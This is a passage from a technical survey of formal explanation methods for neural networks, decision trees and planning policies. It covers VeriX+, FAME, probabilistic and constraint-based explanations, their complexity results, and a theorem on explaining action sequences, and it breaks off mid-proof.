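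QuickXplain, an older algorithm that Wu and colleagues adapted, is an alternative to the binary search. If it can't free the first half of a list, it tries to free the whole second half before splitting either. This departs from the given order and can lead to a smaller explanation, but it requires extra checks.

The table gives averages for fully connected networks (FC) and convolutional networks (CNN), which apply the same small filter across the whole image. CIFAR-10 contains colour photographs of ten kinds of object. The value of ε was 5% for MNIST and 1% for the other datasets. Both VeriX+ columns use the new order.

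| Network | VeriX: pixels | VeriX: time (s) | VeriX+ binary search: pixels | VeriX+ binary search: time (s) | VeriX+ QuickXplain: pixels | VeriX+ QuickXplain: time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, FC | 186.7 | 92.3 | 179.5 | 28.4 | 179.0 | 32.2 |
| MNIST, CNN | 105.7 | 439.2 | 100.8 | 42.0 | 100.6 | 47.4 |
| GTSRB, FC | 529.4 | 614.9 | 333.6 | 149.7 | 333.4 | 196.1 |
| GTSRB, CNN | 569.0 | 1,897.6 | 355.8 | 251.0 | 355.3 | 330.1 |
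| CIFAR-10, FC | 588.9 | 438.0 | 465.8 | 238.8 | 465.7 | 316.9 |
| CIFAR-10, CNN | 664.8 | 1,617.0 | 553.5 | 371.1 | 552.8 | 482.2 |

Nearly all the reduction in size comes from the new order. With the old order, QuickXplain shortens the explanations for the GTSRB convolutional network from 569 pixels to 506. With the new order, it shortens them by only half a pixel and takes 79 seconds longer, so there is little reason to prefer it to the binary search.

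Wu and colleagues also found that an unusually long explanation can signal a wrong prediction or an image that doesn't belong in the dataset. On the fully connected MNIST network, explanations averaged 177 pixels for correct predictions and 399 for wrong ones. When they gave a digit classifier photographs from CIFAR-10, a randomly chosen photograph had a longer explanation than a randomly chosen digit about 93% of the time. For traffic signs the figure was 98%. Explanation size separated the groups better than the network's own confidence did, but confidence is available immediately, while an explanation on this network takes about 42 seconds.

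Bassan and Katz had worked on the amount of computation these checks need in *Towards Formal XAI* (2023). According to Boumazouza and colleagues, Bassan and Katz's method looks for several counterexamples at once, reuses the results of earlier checks and proves bounds on the size of the explanation. By the duality, any feature that can change the decision by itself belongs to every explanation, so the number of such features is a lower bound on the size of any explanation. Boumazouza and colleagues add that the method is still much slower than VeriX+.

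### FAME: freeing many pixels without an order

VeriX+ still needs an exact verifier, which limits the size of the network, and a good order in which to test the pixels. Boumazouza and colleagues point out that choosing a good order requires knowing which pixels matter, which is what the explanation is supposed to reveal. Their system, FAME, avoids both requirements for most of its work by using fast bounds to decide which pixels to free together.

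Features that are safe to free individually may not be safe to free together. The lender's applicant has a guarantor, an income and no debt. Freeing only the guarantor is safe because her income and lack of debt still secure the loan, and freeing only the income is safe because she still has a guarantor. Freeing both is unsafe because the lender refuses people who have neither. A program that ran the two checks in parallel and acted on both results would return {no debt}, which isn't an explanation.

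FAME therefore needs a test for a whole batch of features. It uses linear bounds, which come from replacing the kink in each neuron with straight lines above and below it and carrying these lines through the network. For every rival class i, this gives a linear function that is never lower than the rival's lead over the winning class, fᵢ(x′) − f_c(x′), for any image x′ in the region. Let bᵢ be the value of this function at the original image, where it should be negative. Let cᵢⱼ be the most that a change in pixel j can add to it. The batch certificate for a set of pixels A is

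Φ(A) = maxᵢ ( bᵢ + Σ cᵢⱼ )

where the sum runs over the pixels j in A. If Φ(A) ≤ 0, no rival can overtake the winner however the pixels in A change, so FAME can free them all. The sum accounts for the combined effect that separate checks miss.

The small network from earlier shows how this works. For the input (1, 0), it returns class 1. With ε = 0.68, x₁ can fall to 0.32 and x₂ can rise to 0.68. The linear bound on the rival's lead is then

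y₂ − y₁ ≤ −1.21x₁ + 1.79x₂ − 0.75

At (1, 0) the bound equals −1.96. Freeing x₁ can raise it by at most 0.82, and freeing x₂ can raise it by at most 1.22. Each amount is less than 1.96, so FAME could free either input, but not both, because the two amounts total 2.04.

The true lead never rises above −0.06 in this region, so the network is robust and an exact solver would remove both features, returning the empty set. The bound is too high because the straight line lies above the neuron's actual output. Such an error can leave an unnecessary feature in the explanation but never removes one that has to stay, so loose bounds give valid but longer explanations.

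### The knapsack and the shrinking region

Choosing the largest batch is a knapsack problem, the task of packing as many items as possible without exceeding a limit. Each rival class i has a limit of −bᵢ, and freeing pixel j uses up cᵢⱼ of it. With a single rival, freeing the pixels with the smallest cᵢⱼ first gives the largest batch. With several rivals, a pixel that uses little of one limit may use a lot of another, and finding the largest batch is NP-hard.

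FAME uses a greedy rule instead. For each pixel, it computes the share of each rival's budget that the pixel would use and notes the largest share. It then frees the pixel for which this largest share is smallest. Boumazouza and colleagues give an example with two rivals and three pixels:

| Pixel | Cost for rival 1 (budget 10) | Cost for rival 2 (budget 20) | Largest share |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 2 | 8 | 0.4 |
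| Q | 7 | 4 | 0.7 |
| R | 3 | 3 | 0.3 |

The rule frees R first and then P, which uses 5 of the first budget and 11 of the second. Freeing Q as well would raise the first total to 12, so Q stays fixed. In tests, this rule was about 9 to 12 times faster than solving the knapsack problem exactly with a MILP solver, and a single round left at most about nine more features on average.

The remaining difficulty is that bounds are loosest at the start, when every pixel might change. Suppose a neuron adds up 784 pixels with a weight of 0.1 each, and ε is 0.05. If all the pixels can change, the total can move by 3.92 in either direction. If at most ten can change, it can move by only 0.05, and the bounds on later layers become tighter too. FAME exploits this by limiting how many pixels may change at once:

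1. Assume that at most m of the fixed pixels can change, in addition to those already free. Compute the bounds and use the greedy rule to find a batch of up to m pixels. Do this for every possible m.
2. Free the largest batch found.
3. Repeat both steps with new bounds until no batch passes.
4. Test the remaining pixels individually, still using bounds.

The result may not be minimal, because the bounds can miss pixels that could safely be removed. An optional refinement stage then looks for a minimal explanation. It first runs quick adversarial attacks that alter one pixel at a time. If altering a pixel on its own changes the class, that pixel has to stay, so FAME can keep all such pixels at once. VeriX+ tests the rest with its exact verifier.

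The next table compares the methods, with ε = 5% for MNIST and 1% for GTSRB. The VeriX+ sizes differ from those in the VeriX+ paper, so they are comparable only with the other columns here.

| Network | VeriX+: size | VeriX+: time (s) | FAME, bounds only: size | FAME, bounds only: time (s) | FAME, refined: size | FAME, refined: time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, FC | 280.2 | 13.9 | 225.1 | 8.8 | 224.4 | 13.7 |
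| MNIST, CNN | 159.8 | 56.7 | 122.1 | 5.6 | 113.5 | 33.8 |
| GTSRB, FC | 313.4 | 56.2 | 332.7 | 5.3 | 332.7 | 9.3 |
| GTSRB, CNN | 338.3 | 185.0 | 322.4 | 7.4 | 322.4 | 138.1 |

With bounds only, FAME was faster on every network, and 25 times faster on the largest. Its explanations can be smaller than the minimal ones from VeriX+ because the two systems free pixels in different orders. Refinement removed few further pixels, so on these networks the bounds were already enough to remove nearly every pixel that could be removed.

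Boumazouza and colleagues say that FAME consistently gives smaller explanations, but on the fully connected GTSRB network its explanations were about 19 features larger. On the same network, a single round of freeing left 243 features on average, while repeated rounds, which should only free more, left 333. The two averages may not cover the same images.

### A residual network

The largest test used ResNet-2B, a residual network (one in which some connections skip over layers) with five convolutional layers that classifies 32 × 32-pixel CIFAR-10 images. With ε = 2/255, exact methods ran out of time or memory. FAME finished on every image it processed, and Boumazouza and colleagues believe FAME's explanations are the first formal ones for a network this complex.

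Shrinking the region accounted for most of the freed pixels here. One round freed only 5.5 pixels on average, while repeated rounds freed 476, or 46% of the image, in about 32 minutes on a powerful graphics processor. However, the paper also gives an average of 241 freed pixels for the full procedure, which includes a further stage that can only free more. Depending on which figure is right, the explanations contain roughly 548 or 783 of the 1,024 pixels. Either way, more than half the image has to stay fixed to protect the decision against barely visible changes.

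Deep networks are difficult for FAME because the errors in the bounds accumulate from layer to layer. Boumazouza and colleagues expect tighter bounds to shorten the explanations, and FAME can use them without other changes.

### Simplifying or retraining the network

Bassan and two other groups of co-authors have tried to reduce the computation needed by changing the network. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) replaces the original network with a much smaller one, built so that any explanation of the small network is also valid for the original. Checks on the small network are fast, but because it is an approximation, its explanations may contain unnecessary features. The method then enlarges the network step by step, and the explanation shrinks as the approximation improves. A user can stop at any stage and still have a valid explanation. The paper reports much smaller explanations and shorter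 running times than earlier methods based on verification.

*Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (2025) trains a network to produce its own explanations. Besides a prediction, the network outputs a score for every feature, and the features that score above a threshold form the explanation. During training, each input passes through the network a second time, with the explanation's features kept the same and the others given new values. Training penalises the network if the prediction changes. It also penalises large explanations, because otherwise the network could include every feature.

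Such a network returns an explanation almost instantly, but training on some replacement values doesn't prove that the chosen features are sufficient for all of them. A guarantee would still require an entailment check, although one check would be enough to test sufficiency, instead of one for every pixel.

### Explaining one part of the image at a time

Even a short list of pixels can be hard to interpret. *Formal Explanations for Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Paul, Yu and colleagues, 2024) uses larger units for systems in which a neural network classifies separate parts of an input and a logical program combines the results. The method first explains the program's decision, then explains only the parts of the input on which that decision depends.

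In one example, a system checks whether the first of two handwritten binary numbers is greater than the second. It reads the six digits separately as 000 and 101, and answers no. The first digit of each number is enough to explain the answer, because a three-digit binary number starting with 0 is at most 3 and one starting with 1 is at least 4. Only the images of those two digits need a pixel-level explanation.

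Another task is to find the length of the shortest path that avoids the ghosts in a 5 × 5 grid, given a 10,000-pixel image. Explanations without a distance limit contained 1,617 pixels on average and took about eight minutes. With a limit of ε = 0.2, they contained 1,033. A purely neural system was less accurate (89% compared with 100%) and too large for Marabou to explain in a reasonable time.

Almost all of this saving comes from leaving out whole cells. On average, the logical step marked 17.8% of the grid as relevant, or 1,776 pixels, and the unbounded explanations kept 91% of those. So the main benefit for a reader is the short, easily understood list of relevant cells.

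The method requires the network to classify each part independently. Paul and colleagues also state that minimal explanations at both levels combine into a minimal explanation of the whole. This is true of the binary digits, but it can fail for the complete decision when there are more than two classes. The combined set is still sufficient, but it may include pixels that only distinguish between two classes the program treats alike, and the final answer would be guaranteed without those pixels.

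### Explanations made of concepts

Most image classifiers have no logical program that divides the task into parts. For these, *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* uses concepts such as "harbour" or "forest" as features. It treats the classifier as an encoder, which turns an image into a list of numbers, and a head, which turns that list into a class. Each concept corresponds to a direction in the space of these lists. The method finds these directions with CLIP, a model that places images and text in a shared space, and uses linear maps to translate between that space and the classifier's own. It can then erase a concept from an encoded image.

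A set of concepts is an abductive explanation if the class stays the same whichever of the other concepts the procedure erases. With a vocabulary of 300 concepts, there are too many combinations to test. The team therefore assumes that restoring an erased concept never moves the prediction away from the original class. Under this assumption, one run of the head with all the other concepts erased is enough. The evidence for the assumption is experimental, so the guarantee is conditional on it. The guarantee also covers only combinations of erased concepts, not every possible change to the image.

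These explanations are often short. {harbour} alone was enough for some images of ships, and {forest} alone for some images of deer. The team collected explanations over groups of images that a model treats in the same way, such as all the trucks it misclassifies. The search found hundreds or thousands of explanations, but ten or fewer were enough to cover every image in each of the four groups in the main results. Explanations with one or two concepts generally applied to more images than longer ones.

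Some explanations were strange. For satellite images of annual crops, CLIP's most common explanations included {fairy} and {coal}. The classifier could be relying on irrelevant features, or the concept directions could be at fault. VGG19 had the least plausible explanations of the three types of model tested, and the team suggests that the linear maps to and from CLIP's space may be the cause.

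## Which inputs the guarantee covers, and what it costs

An abductive explanation has to hold even for impossible combinations of feature values, and each of these combinations can force extra features into the explanation. Considering only inputs within a set distance of the original, as in the work on images, excludes many of them. Specifying which inputs are possible addresses the problem more directly.

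Suppose that everyone without debt has an income. This rules out two of the eight loan applicants, those with neither debt nor income. For the applicant with a guarantor, an income and no debt, {no debt} is now an explanation by itself, because anyone without debt also has an income and so gets the loan. The set {income, no debt} still guarantees approval but is no longer minimal, while {guarantor} is still minimal.

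If φ(x) is true exactly when x is possible, the definition becomes

∀x ∈ F : ( xᵢ = vᵢ for every i ∈ S, and φ(x) ) → κ(x) = c

The entailment check only requires giving the solver φ along with the model. The deletion algorithm then works as before for a single decision, but constraints on states cause problems when explaining a whole plan.

*Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues, 2022) works out the consequences for inputs that satisfy φ. The hitting-set duality still holds. Every ordinary minimal explanation contains a minimal explanation under φ, so the smallest explanation can only shrink or stay the same size. Contrastive explanations change in the opposite direction, since each one under φ contains an ordinary one. The loan applicant keeps the contrastive explanation {guarantor, debt} but loses {guarantor, income}, because the only refused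 applicant it leads to has neither income nor debt, which φ rules out.

A constraint can also produce an odd explanation. Yu and colleagues describe a model that returns 1 when at least two of its three yes-or-no features are 1. Without a constraint, the only minimal explanation for the input (1, 1, 0) is the first two features. If the first two features are always 1 whenever the third is 0, then the third feature alone suffices, even though a 0 there counts against the decision. The guarantee is correct, but it depends on a correlation among the inputs, and a reader could easily conclude that a 0 in the third feature pushes the model toward 1.

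### Rules mined from data

Gorji and Rubin had already used constraints in this way, but with small classifiers and invented background knowledge. Yu and colleagues extract the constraints from the training data. Their program removes the class column. For each value of each remaining feature, it then searches for short if-then rules that predict the value without exception in the data. From personal income records, for example, it can learn that anyone whose relationship is "husband" has the status "married".

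Tests of the method used 62 versions of 24 public datasets, with rules of at most five conditions. The table shows the average size of the smallest explanations for boosted trees and binarised neural networks.

| Dataset | Abductive, trees: before | Abductive, trees: after | Abductive, networks: before | Abductive, networks: after | Contrastive, trees: before | Contrastive, trees: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
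| Adult | 5.02 | 2.84 | 7.51 | 3.00 | 1.10 | 2.13 |
| Compas | 3.91 | 3.09 | 4.40 | 2.79 | 1.06 | 1.15 |
| Lending | 1.99 | 1.80 | 4.36 | 2.49 | 1.00 | 2.04 |
| Recidivism | 6.04 | 4.04 | 7.01 | 4.01 | 1.17 | 1.67 |

In the most extreme cases, an abductive explanation of a network shrank from 17 features to 2, and a contrastive explanation of a tree model grew from 1 feature to 15. The growth is an improvement in one respect, because most of these decisions had a single-feature contrastive explanation before the rules were added, and changing only that feature often produced a description of a person who could not exist.

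Fewer heuristic explanations fail the audits when the rules are applied. For boosted trees, the share of anchors that guarantee the decision rose from 14% to 73%, so impossible inputs accounted for most of the failures. The share rose from 38% to 61% for LIME and from 73% to 94% for SHAP. The 94% overstates SHAP's reliability, because Yu and colleagues counted every feature whose score favoured the decision, and the resulting sets were usually much larger than necessary.

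### When a rule is wrong

A rule that holds throughout the training data may still have exceptions elsewhere. For example, an applicant who has never worked or borrowed has no income and no debt. She is refused if she has no guarantor, so {no debt} does not guarantee approval.

On data held back from the search, the average rule was correct for about 99% of rows. With no length limit, the program found about 2,100 rules per dataset. If one dataset matched both averages, a new row would break about 20 of its rules on average. A guarantee that holds only for rows satisfying every rule could therefore leave out many real people.

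Yu and colleagues reduce this problem by listing the rules that an explanation depends on. They find these rules by applying the deletion algorithm to rules instead of features. The guarantee then covers everyone who satisfies the few remaining rules, and a user who doubts one of them can reject it.

A different failure occurs if the input being explained breaks a rule. Fixing its values for the features in that rule leaves no possible inputs, so the entailment check passes without testing anything. In the loan example, {no income, no debt} would "explain" an approval as well as a refusal. A program should therefore first confirm that the input satisfies every rule.

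### Explanations that hold for most inputs

Instead of excluding inputs, one can tolerate some exceptions. Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues (2019), in *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions*, call a set S δ-relevant if

Pr( κ(x) = c | xᵢ = vᵢ for every i ∈ S ) ≥ δ

when all inputs are equally likely. With δ = 1 this is the ordinary definition. With a smaller δ, S is a probabilistic explanation.

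The next table gives the probability of approval for two applicants who each have a guarantor and an income, one with debts and one without.

| Fixed features | Applicant without debt | Applicant with debts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5/8 | 5/8 |
| Income | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| Debt status | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| Income and debt status | 1 | 1/2 |
| Guarantor | 1 | 1 |

With δ = 3/4, {income} is enough to explain either approval. With δ = 0.6, the empty set is enough, because the lender approves more than 60% of all possible applicants. A threshold below the overall approval rate is therefore useless for explaining approvals.

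For the applicant with debts, adding the debts to {income} lowers the probability from 3/4 to 1/2. Because of such drops, the deletion algorithm can return a set that isn't minimal. With δ = 0.6, for example, it returns {guarantor} if it tests the guarantor first, although the empty set also meets the threshold.

A second pass would correct this result, but repeated passes don't always help. *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees* (Arenas, Barceló and colleagues, 2022) gives an example that amounts to a model with three yes-or-no features that returns 1 unless exactly two of them are 1. Take the input (1, 1, 1) and δ = 5/8. Dropping any one feature lowers the probability from 1 to 1/2, so the algorithm keeps all three. Yet dropping all three gives 5/8, which is enough. Proving that a probabilistic explanation is minimal may therefore require checking all its subsets,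 not just those with one feature fewer.

### A measure that can't fall

Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Explanations With Relevant Sets*, avoid the difficulty by limiting a different probability:

Pr( κ(x) ≠ c and xᵢ = vᵢ for every i ∈ S ) ≤ γ

This is the number of exceptions as a share of all inputs, whereas δ concerns only the inputs that agree with S. Fixing another feature can remove exceptions but not add them, so the deletion algorithm works again. For a decision tree, the calculation is a sum over the paths that lead to other classes, and the whole procedure takes polynomial time.

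A set can pass merely because few inputs agree with it. If S fixes five yes-or-no features, only 1/32 of all inputs, about 3%, agree with it, so S passes with γ = 5% whatever the model does with those inputs. The paper's worked example mixes up the two probabilities. The exceptions to a set of two features make up 2.7% of all inputs, and the paper concludes that the decision holds for more than 97% of the inputs that agree with the set. Only a quarter of all inputs agree with it, so as many as 11% of those could be exceptions.

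The same weakness appears in the experiments on large decision trees. In the table, precision is the average share of agreeing inputs that get the same decision, as the Anchors software measures it.

| Dataset | No exceptions: size | γ = 1%: size | γ = 1%: precision (%) | γ = 5%: size | γ = 5%: precision (%) | Anchors: size | Anchors: precision (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| adult | 5.1 | 3.3 | 85.7 | 1.9 | 77.7 | 5.3 | 87.8 |
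| allhyper | 4.4 | 3.0 | 98.4 | 1.0 | 97.7 | 1.2 | 89.5 |
| ann-thyroid | 3.9 | 1.4 | 96.9 | 0.1 | 95.2 | 1.3 | 96.4 |
| fars | 5.9 | 2.0 | 75.2 | 1.7 | 58.6 | 9.0 | 73.5 |
| kddcup | 11.4 | 4.4 | 53.7 | 2.8 | 38.7 | 2.6 | 23.1 |

Izza and colleagues' claim that precision does not drop significantly is fair for the two datasets where it stays above 95%, but not for kddcup, where a 1% limit already cuts it to 54%. At γ = 5%, explanations for ann-thyroid averaged 0.1 features, so most must have been empty. The comparison with Anchors supports the method better. Anchors was less precise on most of the datasets, even though its target was 95%, and it took up to 10.6 seconds per explanation on average, while the new method took less than a second.

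### Cost by type of model

How hard it is to compute an explanation depends on the model, and researchers describe the difficulty with complexity classes:

- A problem is in polynomial time if the time to solve it grows no faster than some fixed power of its size.
- A problem is in NP if a "yes" is quick to verify once someone supplies the right evidence.
- A problem is in coNP if the same is true of a "no". A counterexample, for instance, quickly proves that a set of features is not sufficient.
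- Σ₂ᵖ contains the problems that would be in NP if answers to other NP problems were free.
- #P contains problems of counting solutions, as opposed to finding one.

A problem is complete for a class if it is among the hardest in that class. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) proves or collects the following results for models with yes-or-no features.

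| Question | Decision trees | Linear models | ReLU networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does this set guarantee the decision? | Polynomial | Polynomial | coNP-complete |
| Is there an explanation with at most k features? | NP-complete | Polynomial | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Can changing at most k features change the decision? | Polynomial | Polynomial | NP-complete |
| How many inputs that agree with this set get class 1? | Polynomial | #P-complete | #P-complete |

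In a decision tree, a set of features guarantees the decision if every path to another class conflicts with at least one of the fixed values. A program can check all those paths quickly, so the deletion algorithm is fast too. Finding a smallest explanation is harder because it is again the hitting-set problem, which here means finding a smallest set that includes at least one conflicting feature from each of those paths.

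A linear model adds up weighted features and compares the total with a threshold. The worst case for a set of fixed features is easy to find, because each free feature can be set to its most damaging value independently. To find a smallest explanation, one frees features from least to most damaging and stops before the total could cross the threshold. Counting is hard, however, because very many combinations of the free features' values can fall on either side of the threshold.

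Barceló and colleagues propose measuring how interpretable a type of model is by how much computation it takes to explain. They find that trees do better than networks on every question they compare, and that linear models do better than networks on every question except counting, where the two tie. Neither trees nor linear models are better overall. The researchers don't claim that this is the right notion of interpretability, and a tree with thousands of nodes may take little computation to explain but be impossible to read.

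Monotone models, in which raising a feature never lowers the decision, are another easy case. The lender's rule is monotone if "no debt" is recorded as 1 and "debts" as 0. One can then check whether {guarantor} guarantees approval by setting the other two features to 0 and running the model once, since no other applicant with a guarantor could do worse.

Tree ensembles are much harder to explain than single trees because the decision depends on how paths in different trees combine. Bassan and colleagues note that later hardness results for ensembles are similar to those for neural networks.

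All these complexity classes describe the worst case. The check is coNP-complete for networks, so no method is fast on every network unless P = NP. This result can't be used to predict how long a particular network will take, and solvers found minimal explanations for small tabular networks in a fraction of a second.

### The extra cost of probabilities

Wäldchen and colleagues studied probabilistic explanations of models written as logical formulas. They proved that, for δ at least 1/2 and below 1, deciding whether a δ-relevant set of at most k features exists is NP^PP-complete. The NP part comes from searching through possible sets, and the PP part comes from measuring the probability for each set. PP is the class of problems that involve deciding whether more than half of all possibilities meet a condition.

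In practice, sampling makes the second part easier, because it fails only when the true probability is very close to δ, but the search remains hard. The full set of d features is always a valid answer, and it is at most d times as large as the smallest non-empty valid set. Wäldchen and colleagues show that no polynomial-time method can guarantee a substantially better ratio, such as d^0.9, unless P = NP.

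Arenas and colleagues proved that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm finds a minimal probabilistic explanation for every δ, even when the model is a decision tree. Ordinary minimal explanations of decision trees are easy to find. The probabilities are also easy to compute, so the difficulty lies in the search.

Monotone trees are an exception. When such a tree approves an applicant, fixing a feature at 1 never lowers the probability of approval, and fixing one at 0 never raises it. One can therefore free all the features with value 0 first, then run the deletion algorithm on the rest, where freeing a feature never raises the probability. For the applicant with debts, this means freeing the debts before testing her guarantor and income.

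For other trees, one can settle for a set from which no single feature can be dropped, even if dropping several at once might work. *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* (2022) calls such sets locally minimal and shows that they can be computed in polynomial time for decision trees and several related models. In the experiments reported in *Provably Precise, Succinct and Efficient Explanations for Decision Trees* (Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues, 2022), a polynomial-time algorithm that does not guarantee minimality usually returned minimal sets. The hardness result for trees is therefore a weaker objection in practice than it first appears.

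### Explaining the model instead of one decision

Bassan and colleagues treat all these explanations as one problem: find a small set S whose value v(S) is at least δ. For a probabilistic explanation of one decision, v(S) is the probability defined above. They call this a local explanation, and compare it with a global one, which concerns the model's decisions in general. To compute the global value, draw an input x at random, then draw a second input z that agrees with x on S. The value is the probability that both get the same decision:

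v(S) = E_x [ Pr( κ(z) = κ(x) | zᵢ = xᵢ for every i ∈ S ) ]

Their central result is that the global value never falls when S grows, whatever the distribution of inputs. To see why for a model with two classes, consider a group of inputs that agree on S, and let p be the share that the model approves. Two random members of the group get the same decision with probability p² + (1 − p)². Adding a feature to S splits the group into subgroups whose approval rates, weighted by size, average to p. Because p² + (1 − p)² is convex, its weighted average over the subgroups is at least its value for the whole group.

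For the lender, the global value is 17/32 when S is empty and 18/32 when S contains only the debt status. The probability for the approved applicant with debts fell from 5/8 to 1/2, but larger gains for other applicants outweigh such losses in the average.

The deletion algorithm therefore finds minimal global explanations. With δ = 0.8 it returns {guarantor}, whose value is 26/32. The loop in the paper's pseudocode mistakenly stops as soon as one feature is indispensable, so it would return all three features here. The paper's text gives the correct rule, which is to stop only when no feature can be dropped.

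If the features are independent, the global value is also supermodular, meaning that a feature adds more when more of the others are already known. For the lender, learning the debt status adds 1/32 when nothing else is known, 2/32 when the income is known, and 4/32 when both the income and the guarantor are known. For contrastive explanations, the value is the probability that the decision changes when only the features in S vary. This equals 1 minus the global value of the features outside S, so each feature adds less as S grows.

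A greedy method works well when the gains from adding features shrink as the set grows. It starts with an empty set and repeatedly adds the feature that raises the value most. Bassan and colleagues use this method to find a global contrastive explanation that is larger than the smallest possible one by at most a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of rows in the dataset. A similar bound holds for sufficient sets, with an extra term that depends on how much the gains vary.

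These results hold even for neural networks and tree ensembles if a fixed dataset replaces the full feature space. It is then enough to run the model on every row and compare rows that agree on S. For local explanations of the same models on the same kind of data, finding even a minimal set is NP-hard, and no method can approximate the smallest size within any bounded factor unless P = NP.

The dataset makes the computation fast, but the guarantee no longer covers inputs outside it. If every row has a different income, {income} also gets the maximum value of 1 whatever the model predicts, so one would have to group such values into ranges first. The approximation results also assume independent features, which real datasets rarely have, because such a dataset would have to contain every combination of the values that occur in it.

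Global explanations also serve a different purpose from local ones. An auditor could learn from {guarantor} that this feature largely determines the lender's decisions, but a refused applicant would still need a local explanation to learn whether her own lack of a guarantor was enough to force the refusal.

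## Explaining a whole plan: definition, theorem and algorithm

Each action that a planning policy takes changes the state in which it chooses the next one. In *Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making*, Baier, Keane and colleagues discuss difficulties that arise in explaining such sequences but not in explaining a single decision. In Selvey and colleagues' toll-road example, a driver, Yvette, has no cash at first but has some when she reaches the gate, so combining the reasons for all her actions would give a contradictory description of her situation.

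Selvey and colleagues therefore look for conditions on the starting state alone. They prove that entailment checks on single actions are enough to find these conditions, provided the actions are simple.

### States, actions and trajectories

The setting is classical planning, in which every action has one predictable result. A state gives a value to each variable in a finite list. The variables in Yvette's state could be the day, the weather, whether she has cash, whether she has a pass, and her location. A partial state gives values to only some of the variables, and its completions are all the full states that agree with it. For example, the partial state {no cash, no pass} has one completion for each combination of day, weather and location.

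An action has preconditions and effects, which are both partial states. The action is applicable only in states that satisfy its preconditions. Its effects are the values that it sets, and all other variables keep their values. One way to write the actions for Yvette's trip is:

| Step | Action | Preconditions | Effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Drive to the cash machine | At home | At the cash machine |
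| 2 | Withdraw cash | At the cash machine | Has cash |
| 3 | Drive to the toll gate | At the cash machine | At the toll gate |
| 4 | Pay the toll | At the toll gate, has cash | Past the gate |
| 5 | Drive to the destination | Past the gate | At the destination |

Yvette follows a policy with four rules:

1. If she has passed the gate, has a pass or has cash, she continues towards her destination.
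2. Otherwise, if she isn't at the cash machine, she drives there.
3. Otherwise, if it is sunny, she withdraws cash.
4. Otherwise, she buys a pass online.

Here, paying the toll counts as continuing towards the destination. If she starts at home on a sunny Friday with neither cash nor a pass, the policy returns the five actions in the table. The resulting series of states and actions is the policy's trajectory from that starting state.

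Progressing a partial state through an action sets the variables that the action affects to their new values and leaves the rest unchanged. For example, driving to the cash machine turns {no cash, at home} into {no cash, at the cash machine}. A variable without a value gets one only if the action sets it, so withdrawing cash turns {at the cash machine} into {at the cash machine, has cash}.

Selvey and colleagues add two conventions so that a policy can return a sequence of any length. First, some action is always applicable, even if it only does nothing. Second, the policy returns a special goal action, which changes nothing, exactly when it has reached the goal.

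### A condition on the starting state

Let πⁿ(s) be the first n actions that the policy π returns from state s. A partial state z explains the sequence a₁, …, aₙ when

∀s ∈ S : ( s completes z ) → πⁿ(s) = a₁, …, aₙ

where S is the set of all states. With n = 1, this is the definition for a single action. Bassan and colleagues use a different definition for sequences, which can fix features at every step.

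As with classifiers, there may be several minimal explanations. For example, if Yvette is at home with both cash and a pass, her first action is to drive straight to the gate. Either {at home, has cash} or {at home, has a pass} explains that action.

If the sequence ends with the goal action, its explanation also guarantees success, because the policy returns that action only in goal states. Every completion of the partial state then leads to the goal by the same sequence of actions.

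A policy that never reaches the goal eventually repeats a loop of states forever. In this case, explaining |S| actions is enough, where |S| is the number of states. Selvey and colleagues suggest L × |S| actions, where L is the length of the loop, and add that a better bound may exist. To see why |S| is enough, we can group the states by their first k actions. Raising k by one either splits a group or leaves the grouping unchanged for good. There can't be more than |S| groups, so the splitting must end by k = |S|, and two states that share their first |S| actions share all later ones. Even this bound is impractical for most problems, since 20 yes-or-no variables already give more than a million states.

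### One copy of the network per step

The direct way to check a candidate z, which Selvey and colleagues call the naive algorithm, is to put the whole sequence into one set of constraints. It makes n copies of both the state variables and the policy network. Constraints link each state to the next through the effects of the planned action, and the solver searches for a completion of z from which the policy returns a different action in at least one step.

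The constraints always apply the planned action, even if the policy would have chosen another. This is harmless because a search for exceptions only has to find the first departure from the plan, and the policy would actually reach every state up to that point.

A deletion algorithm based on this check needs only one solver call per variable, but each call involves n copies of the network. If the plan has five steps and ten neurons in each copy have an uncertain sign, a single call could involve 2⁵⁰ cases, or about a quadrillion. Five separate calls with one network each would involve at most 5 × 2¹⁰ = 5,120 cases. Separate calls are therefore attractive, although solvers rarely have to go through every case.

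### One check per step

Theorem 1 in the paper allows separate calls. Start with z₁ = z and progress it through each action in turn, so that zᵢ₊₁ is the result of progressing zᵢ through aᵢ. Then

z explains a₁, …, aₙ ⟺ zᵢ explains aᵢ for every i from 1 to n

For {sunny, no cash, no pass, at home}, the five partial states are:

| Step | Partial state | Action to guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sunny, no cash, no pass, at home | Drive to the cash machine |
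| 2 | Sunny, no cash, no pass, at the cash machine | Withdraw cash |
| 3 | Sunny, has cash, no pass, at the cash machine | Drive to the toll gate |
| 4 | Sunny, has cash, no pass, at the toll gate | Pay the toll |
| 5 | Sunny, has cash, no pass, past the gate | Drive to the destination |

Each partial state guarantees its action on any day of the week, so by the theorem the partial state in the first row explains the whole trip. "No cash" describes the start and "has cash" results from the second action, so they don't contradict each other.

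If every step passes its check, z explains the sequence. The proof starts by running the policy from any completion of z. This state completes z₁, so the policy returns a₁. Applying a₁ sets the same values in the state as in z₁, so the new state completes z₂ and the policy returns a₂. The same argument applies to each remaining step.

The converse takes more work to prove. Suppose z explains the whole sequence. Then the policy returns a₂ in every state it can reach by taking a₁ from a completion of z. But z₂ explains a₂ only if the policy returns a₂ in every completion of z₂, so the proof has to show that the policy can reach all of these completions in this way.

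Preconditions are the key. A policy returns only applicable actions, so any explanation of a₁ must contain all of a₁'s preconditions. If it left one out, some completion would violate that precondition, and the policy could not return a₁ there. Now take any completion t of z₂ and construct a state s that leads to it:

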